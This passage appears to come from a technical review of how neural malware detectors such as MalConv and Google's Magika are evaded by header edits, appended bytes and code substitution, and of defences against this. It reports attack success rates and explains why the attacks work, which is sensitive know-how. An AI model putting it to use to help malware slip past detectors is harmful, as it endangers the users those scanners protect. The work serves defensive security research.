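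Changing a program's instructions can alter MalConv's verdict only if MalConv relies at least partly on code. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) tested three raw-byte networks by changing instructions that the program executes, without changing what the code does. Some changes replaced instructions with equivalent ones, and others moved pieces of code elsewhere in the file.

The two kinds of change together made nearly all the tested malware evade MalConv, according to the summary by Dasgupta and Osman. They add that one modification was enough for a little over half of the files and about 100 were enough for 90%. It is unclear what counts as one modification. Their review counted repeated passes as separate changes in the header experiment, so one modification here may be a pass over the whole program rather than one altered instruction.

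This result shows that code affects MalConv's score. It is strong evidence against the most literal reading of the 2019 abstract, that the network learns nothing meaningful from the code section. But part of the success came from moving code, which adds bytes in a new place and can require changes to the section table. The replacements alone are a cleaner test because they change only code bytes.

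Even if changing only the code let malware evade MalConv, this would show only that MalConv is sensitive to code, because a code window with no influence on the original verdict could gain influence once its bytes change. An experiment that measures reliance would have to remove the evidence in the code without searching for replacement bytes that fool the network. The attribution study by Perasso and colleagues supports reliance more directly, since code received more than half of the total attribution, subject to the usual doubts about attribution.

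### A region with no attribution can still decide the verdict

The experiments with added bytes succeeded because MalConv uses global max pooling, which keeps only each filter's largest response across all windows. An added window can supply that maximum if its response is large enough, which has little to do with what MalConv used in the original file.

The earlier example of max pooling had two inputs, 3 for a window in the headers and 2 for a window in the code. The overlay can be a third input, with a value of 0:

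$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$$

The file is now $(3, 2, 0)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assign 3 to the headers, 0 to the code and 0 to the overlay. The overlay's attribution has to be 0 because its value is the same in the file and the baseline. But if someone raises the overlay's value to 5, the output rises from 3 to 5, and the overlay alone determines it.

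To turn this into a verdict, suppose that the filter detects evidence that a file is benign, and that the malicious score is $\sigma(4 - f)$:

| Overlay value | Pooled response | Malicious score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.73 | malicious |
| 2 | 3 | 0.73 | malicious |
| 5 | 5 | 0.27 | benign |

MalConv did not rely on the overlay in this invented file, so deleting the overlay would not have changed the verdict, but putting the right content there does. Perasso and colleagues found an average attribution of zero on the overlay, which does not show that attackers can't use it to evade detection.

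Another difficulty is that raising the overlay from 0 to 2, as in the middle row, has no effect because the headers still have the largest response. The gradient with respect to the overlay is zero until its value passes 3, so it gives a gradient-based search no direction. A search that tries larger random changes might jump past 3.

In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio and colleagues inserted new bytes before the first section. Their white-box search did poorly on MalConv because the gradients there were mostly zero. They suggested that MalConv's attention to the header left the rest of the file with little influence. But a black-box search, which needed no gradients and could query the network up to 3,000 times per file, succeeded with the same kind of insertion, so the zero gradients seem to have hidden MalConv's sensitivity to that region.

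Added content also has a limitation that edits to existing bytes do not share. If $m_k$ is the pooled response of filter $k$ and $a_k$ is the largest response to the new windows, the new pooled response is

$$m_k' = \max(m_k, a_k) \ge m_k$$

Appending bytes can raise a filter's response but never lower it, as long as the original windows stay intact, including at least one window of pure padding if the file had any. The appended bytes can't remove evidence that the file is malicious, so they have to outweigh it by activating filters that push the score towards benign. Editing a window that already produces the highest response for many filters can both lower the responses that indicate malware and raise others.

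Changing a few header bytes may be enough to evade the detector because so many filters respond to the same part of the file. The window counts by Raff and colleagues suggest that a single header window can supply the largest response for dozens of filters, so changing it can alter much of the evidence at once. If the detector relies on headers, header edits should succeed and should work better than appended bytes, as they did in the comparison by Dasgupta and Osman.

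The 52 evasions are what one would expect from a network that relies on the headers, but they would also be possible in a network that doesn't. Even if the first window had won no filter in the original file, a search might have found bytes that made it win some. Edits that nobody tuned to MalConv, such as the transferred header edits and perhaps the disarmed files, are stronger evidence of reliance.

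### What the experiments leave out

Most of the high evasion rates depend on white-box access to the trained network, which an attacker would seldom have for a commercial product. Suciu and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between copies of the network, which suggests that a substitute might not help. GAMMA and other black-box searches also fooled MalConv, but they needed many queries. Lucas and colleagues report that their altered programs fooled some commercial antivirus products, succeeding 85% of the time in certain cases.

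The samples are small and not very representative. The main tests used between 60 and 400 malware files, mostly from public collections. Appending bytes also has no effect on files that exceed the model's input limit. In Suciu and colleagues' sample of 200 malware files, 13% exceeded MalConv's 2 MB limit, so the model would not have read anything added at the end. Appending had little effect on BBDNN partly because its 100 KB limit excludes many more files, and this protection does not come from having learned better features.

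Many of the changes are easy to detect or undo. Demetrio and colleagues say that the altered DOS header would not fool a human expert, since anyone can replace it with a normal one. A detector could do the same automatically before it classifies a file. Kolosnjaji and colleagues note that inspecting the headers or section table would reveal appended bytes, and in *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio and colleagues describe similar checks for the space before the first section. Each check would stop one kind of edit without changing the features MalConv had learned.

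Changes to instructions are harder to undo because the program needs the altered code. Lucas and colleagues identified defences that stopped more than 80% of their attempts, but warned that those defences might fail against new methods. They recommended combining raw-byte networks with detection methods that do not use machine learning.

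## Newer detectors and defences

Most of the evasion experiments on MalConv tested a few networks on a few hundred files. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors against the same set of changes, and most of the raw-byte networks did badly. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, MalConv scored 0.18 and BBDNN 0.79. However, the scale mainly measures how well a detector withstands large amounts of added content, so these scores are weak evidence about headers.

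In principle, several defences would stop attacks that edit the unused bytes of the DOS header. Fewer would help against changes to the PE headers, and some make a detector easier to mislead with content from benign programs.

### Thirty detectors trained on the same files

EXE-Bench, whose team includes Demetrio, Biggio and Roli from the 2019 attribution study, trained 30 detectors on the same 600,000 or so files from the first edition of EMBER. One was Anderson and Roth's ensemble of decision trees, which uses features from a parser. Five were neural networks without a parser: MalConv with its original 2 MB limit, BBDNN, AvastNet, a small network called NGramConv, and ResNet18, an image-recognition network that receives each program as a greyscale picture. The other 24 were versions of the first four of these networks that vote over parts of a file.

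For the robustness test, the researchers altered 5,000 unpacked programs from EMBER's test set in three ways. The smallest change overwrote the DOS header and stub, except for the signature and the pointer. The second, called content shift, inserted new bytes between the headers and the first section. The third, GAMMA, adds content from benign programs and can enlarge a file by megabytes. The searches used only the detectors' outputs, and the researchers also tested the files made for each detector on all the others.

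They combined the results into one number:

$$R = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} D(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

Here $D(\epsilon)$ is the share of malware that the detector still catches after a change of $\epsilon$ bytes, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest change in the benchmark. A detector that catches everything scores 1.

The table shows the detectors without voting. The later files come from the Speakeasy collection and date from 2019 to 2022.

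| Detector | Input | F1, EMBER test files | F1, later files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | parser features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN | 102,400 bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 2,000,000 bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | 512,000 bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| AvastNet | 512,000 bytes | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ResNet18 | 256 × 256 picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

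AvastNet's robustness score means little because this copy already classified unaltered files poorly. By contrast, ResNet18 did well on unaltered files, but even the two weakest tests, the DOS header edit and content shift, defeated it. Ponte and colleagues attribute this to the conversion of programs to pictures, which puts unrelated parts of a program next to each other. New content also tends to form solid blocks in the picture, which disrupt the network's filters.

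### A score dominated by large changes

The robustness score gives every byte of change equal weight, so the header edits hardly count. Suppose that the largest change is 2,000,000 bytes. A detector that misses every file with up to 4,096 changed bytes, but catches all the others, scores

$$1 - \frac{4{,}096}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.998$$

A detector with the opposite behaviour, which catches every file with a small change and misses all the rest, scores 0.002. The researchers measured only some sizes of change and estimated the curve between them, so missing files with small changes could lower a detector's score by somewhat more than 0.002, but the loss would still be a minor part of the total.

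MalConv's 0.18 therefore shows that adding benign content still works well against a newly trained copy. Ponte and colleagues don't score each kind of change separately, so the result doesn't show whether the DOS header edit works as well as it did in 2019, when 52 of 60 files evaded detection. The detection rate for changes of a few hundred bytes would be better evidence of that than the area under the whole curve.

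### Headers fill more of BBDNN's input

Exposure to headers does not seem to make a detector fragile. In a program with 1,024 bytes of headers, the headers take up 1% of BBDNN's maximum input but only 0.05% of MalConv's, yet BBDNN's robustness score is more than four times as high. The decision trees score highest, although their parser takes many of its features from the headers.

Ponte and colleagues suggest that BBDNN benefits from reading only the first 100 KB of a file. GAMMA can add a lot of benign content, but most of it may lie beyond that point, where it can't affect the verdict. The six voting versions of BBDNN scored between 0.45 and 0.62, while no version of the other networks scored above 0.19. Something the BBDNN versions share must protect them, and the short input is a good candidate.

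Input length can't be the only factor, because NGramConv reads about a quarter as much as MalConv and still has a lower score. BBDNN's versions also share a five-layer design, which could be another factor. Training MalConv with a 100 KB limit and repeating the test would help separate the effects of input length and design.

As in the appending experiments, protection from a short input doesn't mean that BBDNN has learned better features. The input limit also prevents it from detecting malicious content later in the file, a weakness that Raff and colleagues pointed out for the 2 MB version of MalConv in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory*.

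The decision trees need a different explanation, because their features cover the whole file. The parser extracts particular fields, and overwriting the DOS header leaves most of them unchanged. Other features are statistics over all the bytes, which a small edit barely alters. So a detector can depend heavily on the PE headers and still tolerate changes to the DOS header.

Ponte and colleagues propose that headers help detectors keep working as malware changes. They argue that code and data may look completely different after a few years, while headers and import tables change less. They suggest this is one reason some networks that vote over fixed-size chunks did well on the later files, since voting could give more weight to the headers.

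Their scores don't support the claim about voting. With voting over fixed-size chunks, F1 on the later files fell from 0.67 to 0.66 for BBDNN, from 0.70 to 0.63 for NGramConv and from 0.52 to 0.45 for MalConv. AvastNet improved from 0.03 to 0.54, but it had hardly worked without voting. The headers also normally fit into one chunk and get one vote, which reduces their influence in a large file. Headers may still be more stable than code, but the experiment didn't test this by hiding them.

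### A few bytes in Google's file-type model

A network that reads only a small part of each file is unaffected by content elsewhere in the file, but small edits to the part it reads can still cause errors. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found this with Magika, a Google model that reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end.

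Magika identifies file types, not malware. Gmail uses it, along with other checks, to send attachments to a suitable malware scanner, such as one for PDF documents. If Magika misidentifies the type, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed for it. The beginning of a file is legitimate evidence of its type, since most formats start with bytes that identify them.

The researchers tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types, with full access to its network. Ignoring whether the files would still work, they misled it on 90% of them by changing five bytes. They then repeated the test on seven common formats, changing only bytes that the format allows to vary, and needed 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate. Windows programs were not among the seven formats, and the paper doesn't report how the changed bytes were divided between the start, middle and end.

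Thirteen bytes are 0.8% of Magika's input, a much larger share than the 58 DOS header bytes make up of MalConv's. Nasr and colleagues also compare the change with the network's input instead of the whole file. By that measure, Magika isn't unusually sensitive for a neural network, but it looks fragile because it bases its decision on a tiny part of the file.

In one end-to-end test, run with Google's permission, Gmail delivered a malicious PDF between two accounts that the researchers controlled. They had also altered the file to get past Gmail's other checks, so Magika's error was not the only reason it was delivered. But the result shows that a weakness in one network can matter in a working security system.

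The researchers first tested whether small differences between the public model and the one Gmail uses could serve as a defence. Retraining the model from a different random start reduced the attack's success rate with ten changed bytes from 90% to 35%. But most of that protection disappeared when they made each altered file mislead many substitute models at once. Reading the bytes from slightly different positions also lost most of its benefit against such files.

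By contrast, files that Suciu and colleagues made to fool one copy of MalConv almost never fooled another. They may have underestimated how well such changes can transfer, because they used a single copy to make each file and the copies had different training data.

Nasr and colleagues got better results by scrambling the input with a secret key. They split it into 16-byte blocks and applied one round of AES to each, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. They then trained the network on the scrambled bytes. Identical blocks remain identical after scrambling, so the network can still learn recurring patterns, but someone without the key can't easily predict how changing a byte will alter the network's input.

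Against the defended model, changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 512 substitute models. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, because large random changes can also mislead the model. One round of the defence had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduced it significantly. Google has put the defence into Gmail's production classifier.

The defence leaves the network's weaknesses in place but makes them harder to find. Someone with the key and the network could still find a few bytes that change the answer, and a long enough search using only the outputs might find them too. The defence also doesn't make the network rely on different parts of the file. If anything, the network should rely more on content at fixed positions, such as the start of a header, because moving a pattern by one byte changes how it is divided into blocks and therefore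 how it is scrambled.

### Newer networks with few tests of what they use

MalwareFormer uses a new architecture to improve accuracy, but its results do not show which bytes produce that accuracy. It is a transformer, a kind of network in which each part of the input can draw on information from other parts. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) took a transformer already trained on the bytes of image files and trained it further on Windows programs. They report 98.35% accuracy from the first 50 KB of each file, though another table in the paper gives 98.13% at that length. With the same input limit, they report 95.71% for MalConv and 97.98% for AvastNet.

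The study includes no attribution analysis and no test with deliberately altered files. Its comparison of input lengths gives some evidence about which part of a file matters. Accuracy was 98.13% with 50 KB and 98.48% with 200 KB, so most of the useful content is evidently near the start. But 50 KB is about fifty times the 1,024 bytes of headers in Anderson and Roth's example, and is enough to hold that entire program, so the comparison can't show whether the network relies on headers or code.

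Eljamal and Hendawi also grouped the files by entropy, a measure of how random their bytes look. Entropy ranges from 0 to 8, and packed or encrypted content usually has a high value. Among the 5,011 test files with entropy between 7 and 8, MalwareFormer missed only 0.08% of the malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign files. Its accuracy on this group was still 99.06%.

These figures are compatible only if benign files were rare. If $b$ is the number of benign files in the group, the errors must satisfy

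$$0.1424\,b + 0.0008\,(5{,}011 - b) \approx 0.0094 \times 5{,}011$$

which gives a $b$ of about 300, or 6% of the group. If the training files had a similar mix, treating random-looking bytes as malicious would have been an easy way to get most labels right. MalwareFormer has a different design from MalConv, but like the copy that Fleshman and colleagues tested on packed files, it seems to have learned that packing suggests malware.

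In *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory*, Raff and colleagues introduced a successor to MalConv with a mechanism that suppresses the response to one part of a file depending on what the network finds elsewhere. This mechanism raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.3% on the harder 2018 edition of EMBER. Letting the original MalConv read whole files instead of the first 2 MB made almost no difference, although 14% of the files were longer than that.

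The researchers examined which content the network's max pooling selected in one malicious program. With the new mechanism, the number of filters that selected the names of internet functions rose from 0 to 10, and the number that selected suspicious web addresses rose from 3 to 6. The number that selected some innocuous file-handling functions fell from 3 to 1. The network had apparently learned that internet functions are more suspicious in a program that contains such addresses. This would be hard for the original MalConv to learn because its windows can't influence one another.

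This single example accounts for only 17 of the network's 256 filters, and the rest could have selected the headers. Like Raff and colleagues' earlier window counts, it shows where the largest responses came from but doesn't measure how much the score depended on them. The paper reports no evasion test of the new network.

### Giving unused bytes a fixed value

The most direct defence against a DOS header edit is to replace the 58 unused bytes with the same fixed values in every file, both in training and before each verdict. Let $N(x)$ be file $x$ after this replacement. If $x'$ differs from $x$ only in those bytes, then

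$$N(x') = N(x), \quad\text{so}\quad f(N(x')) = f(N(x))$$

The edit can't change the score, whatever the network has learned. The network also can't learn a spurious correlation from bytes that never vary. Slack space could be handled the same way, though a parser would first have to locate it.

The loss of accuracy should be small if the unused bytes contain little information. The closest evidence is the stripping experiment by Abusnaina and colleagues, in which MalConv's AUC was only slightly lower after retraining on stripped malware. Detection at a low false-alarm rate fell much more, but the stripping also went well beyond the DOS header.

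A broader version sets every non-executable byte to zero. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work that found this greatly reduced evasion through non-executable parts of a file while accuracy stayed high. Taken literally, the rule would remove the headers along with the data, so the high accuracy would be strong evidence that a network can do without them. But the summary gives no figures and doesn't specify what happened to the headers. The defence can also fail if someone disguises which bytes are executable.

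Code is harder to normalise. A detector could convert equivalent instructions to one standard form, but it would have to account for every substitution an attacker might use and disassemble each program first. Hiding a random 25% of the executable bytes is simpler but less effective. When Lucas and colleagues tried it, the success rate of an attack that moves code fell from 86% to 65%, but the share of malware detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate also fell, from 96% to 56%, a drop far too large for most uses.

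None of these methods makes it safe for a detector to rely on the PE header fields that Windows needs. Overwriting all of those fields with constants would discard real information about the program. The detector can only normalise fields that have no effect, such as an unused checksum, and doing so removes any information they held about how the file was built.

### Weights that can't count in a file's favour

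Fleshman and colleagues proposed another defence in 2019, a network with non-negative weights. In MalConv, added content works by activating filters that count as evidence for a benign verdict. If every weight after max pooling is zero or positive, there are no such filters. With a single output layer, the malicious score before the sigmoid is

$$z = b + \sum_k u_k m_k, \qquad u_k \ge 0$$

where $m_k$ is the pooled response of filter $k$, $u_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Because appended content can't lower these responses while the original windows stay intact, the score can't fall, however much benign material someone adds to the end.

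Header edits, unlike additions, change windows that already exist. As in the earlier example of a gate, new bytes in the DOS header can suppress a filter's response, and if that response has a positive weight, the malicious score also falls. Non-negative weights therefore protect against additions but not against the removal or suppression of evidence. This weakness is worse if a network takes much of its evidence from the headers.

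The restriction also prevents the network from using signs that a program is harmless, such as an entry for a digital signature, which probably explains some of the loss in accuracy. The network could still learn that a missing signature is suspicious, but only by finding a filter that responds to the absence. Raff and colleagues confirm in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory* that the defence reduces accuracy, without saying by how much, and they describe it as only moderately effective for a MalConv with a 2 MB limit. The defence would be more useful in a network that reads whole files.

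### Training on altered malware

In adversarial training, researchers alter malware to mislead a network, then train the network on the altered files with the correct label. The network can learn to discount the changes that misled it. Unlike normalisation, this method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which bytes are irrelevant, but it needs examples of the changes the network should resist.

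Lucas and colleagues tested raw-byte detectors against three kinds of change: replacing instructions with equivalent ones, moving code elsewhere, and adding bytes that the program doesn't execute. The table shows how often each kind succeeded before and after the best training against it.

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Moved code | 90% | 5% |
| Replaced instructions | 26% | 6% |
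| Added bytes | 84% | 30% |

Training on random changes of the same types gave no useful protection. Training helped only when a search had optimised the changes against the network. Training against one kind of change sometimes helped against another, and a network trained on all three did almost as well against each as a network trained on that one alone.

None of the three changes targets the headers. The partial protection against unfamiliar changes suggests header edits might also become harder, but the experiment didn't test this. If they didn't become harder, the obvious next step would be to train on edited headers. In principle, this could teach MalConv to ignore the 58 unused bytes, since those bytes would keep changing while the label stayed the same.

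Adversarial training of Magika had two drawbacks that might apply here too. Training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. The protection was also limited to the size of change used in training, and when Nasr and colleagues changed more bytes, their attacks soon succeeded almost every time.

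Computing time is another obstacle. Lucas and colleagues needed over 140 parallel processes on 13 servers to cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addressed the problem again. Ponte and colleagues still found the methods too slow for their benchmark, EXE-Bench, so it has no scores for this defence.

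Retraining a detector can also make it miss malware it used to catch. Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed EXE-scanner, an add-on that works alongside an existing detector and looks for deliberately altered malware. The original network is unchanged, so any reliance it has on headers remains.

### Voting over parts of a file

A voting detector classifies many partial views of a file and uses the majority verdict. Some classify separate chunks of the file, while others classify copies with randomly deleted or masked bytes. Both approaches limit the influence of any one region, and both can come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that changes below a certain size won't alter the verdict.

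For chunks, the guarantee follows from counting votes. If a change affects at most $\Delta$ chunks, it can turn at most $\Delta$ malicious votes into benign ones, and each of these reduces the majority by two. The malicious verdict is safe if

$$n_{\text{malicious}} - n_{\text{benign}} > 2\Delta$$

Suppose a 1 MB file is split into 32 chunks of 32,768 bytes, with 20 chunks voted malicious and 12 benign. The headers, including the PE headers, all lie in the first chunk, so rewriting them in place could change at most one vote, making the count 19 to 13.

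Insertions are harder to cover. New bytes before the first section move everything after them, so nearly every chunk has different content. Each added chunk also adds a vote. If someone adds ten chunks from benign programs and all of them get benign votes, the result in the example becomes 20 malicious votes to 22 benign. The detector then calls the file benign, although all 20 malicious chunks are still classified correctly.

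Random deletion leads to a similar guarantee. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues deleted as much as 99.5% of the bytes in each copy. The probability that all 58 unused DOS header bytes disappear from a given copy is

$$0.995^{58} \approx 0.75$$

In those cases the bytes' values don't matter, so editing them can change at most about 25% of the votes and can't overturn a malicious majority of more than 75%. The protection falls quickly as the edit gets larger. Even if every copy gets a malicious vote, the guarantee ends at 138 changed bytes, because beyond that fewer than half the copies are sure to contain none of them.

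Certificates of this kind hold only with high probability, because a detector has to estimate the votes from a sample of copies. Ponte and colleagues put the number needed at about 4,000 per file. They lacked the computing power for this and didn't measure the guarantees. They did test the detectors' ordinary verdicts, with these results for MalConv and BBDNN:

| Version | MalConv F1 | MalConv robustness | BBDNN F1 | BBDNN robustness |
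|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Chunks of fixed size | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Fixed number of chunks | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Consecutive chunks, sized to the file | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Chunks from random places | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Random deletion | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Random masking | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The F1 scores are for unaltered EMBER files. Voting usually lowered them by a few points, although BBDNN with random deletion did slightly better than BBDNN alone. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers set the ordinary networks to a 1% false-alarm rate and left the voting detectors at a simple majority.

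Voting reduced robustness in all these cases. Ponte and colleagues think GAMMA is responsible, because many of the partial views then contain mostly benign content and are classified as benign. The voting detectors were too slow to attack directly, so the researchers tested them only on files optimised against other detectors. Even on this easier test, they did worse than the networks without voting. For AvastNet and NGramConv, most kinds of voting raised the score, but never above 0.19.

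Random deletion is also slow. Judging by the benchmark's speed scores, BBDNN took about 0.02 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with about three seconds with random deletion. Chunk voting was much faster than random deletion, and in some cases slightly faster than the original network.

The low robustness scores are consistent with the certificates, because a certificate covers small changes, whereas the benchmark's score depends mostly on changes of hundreds of kilobytes or more. A voting version of MalConv could reliably withstand edits to the DOS header and still accept malware padded with enough benign content.
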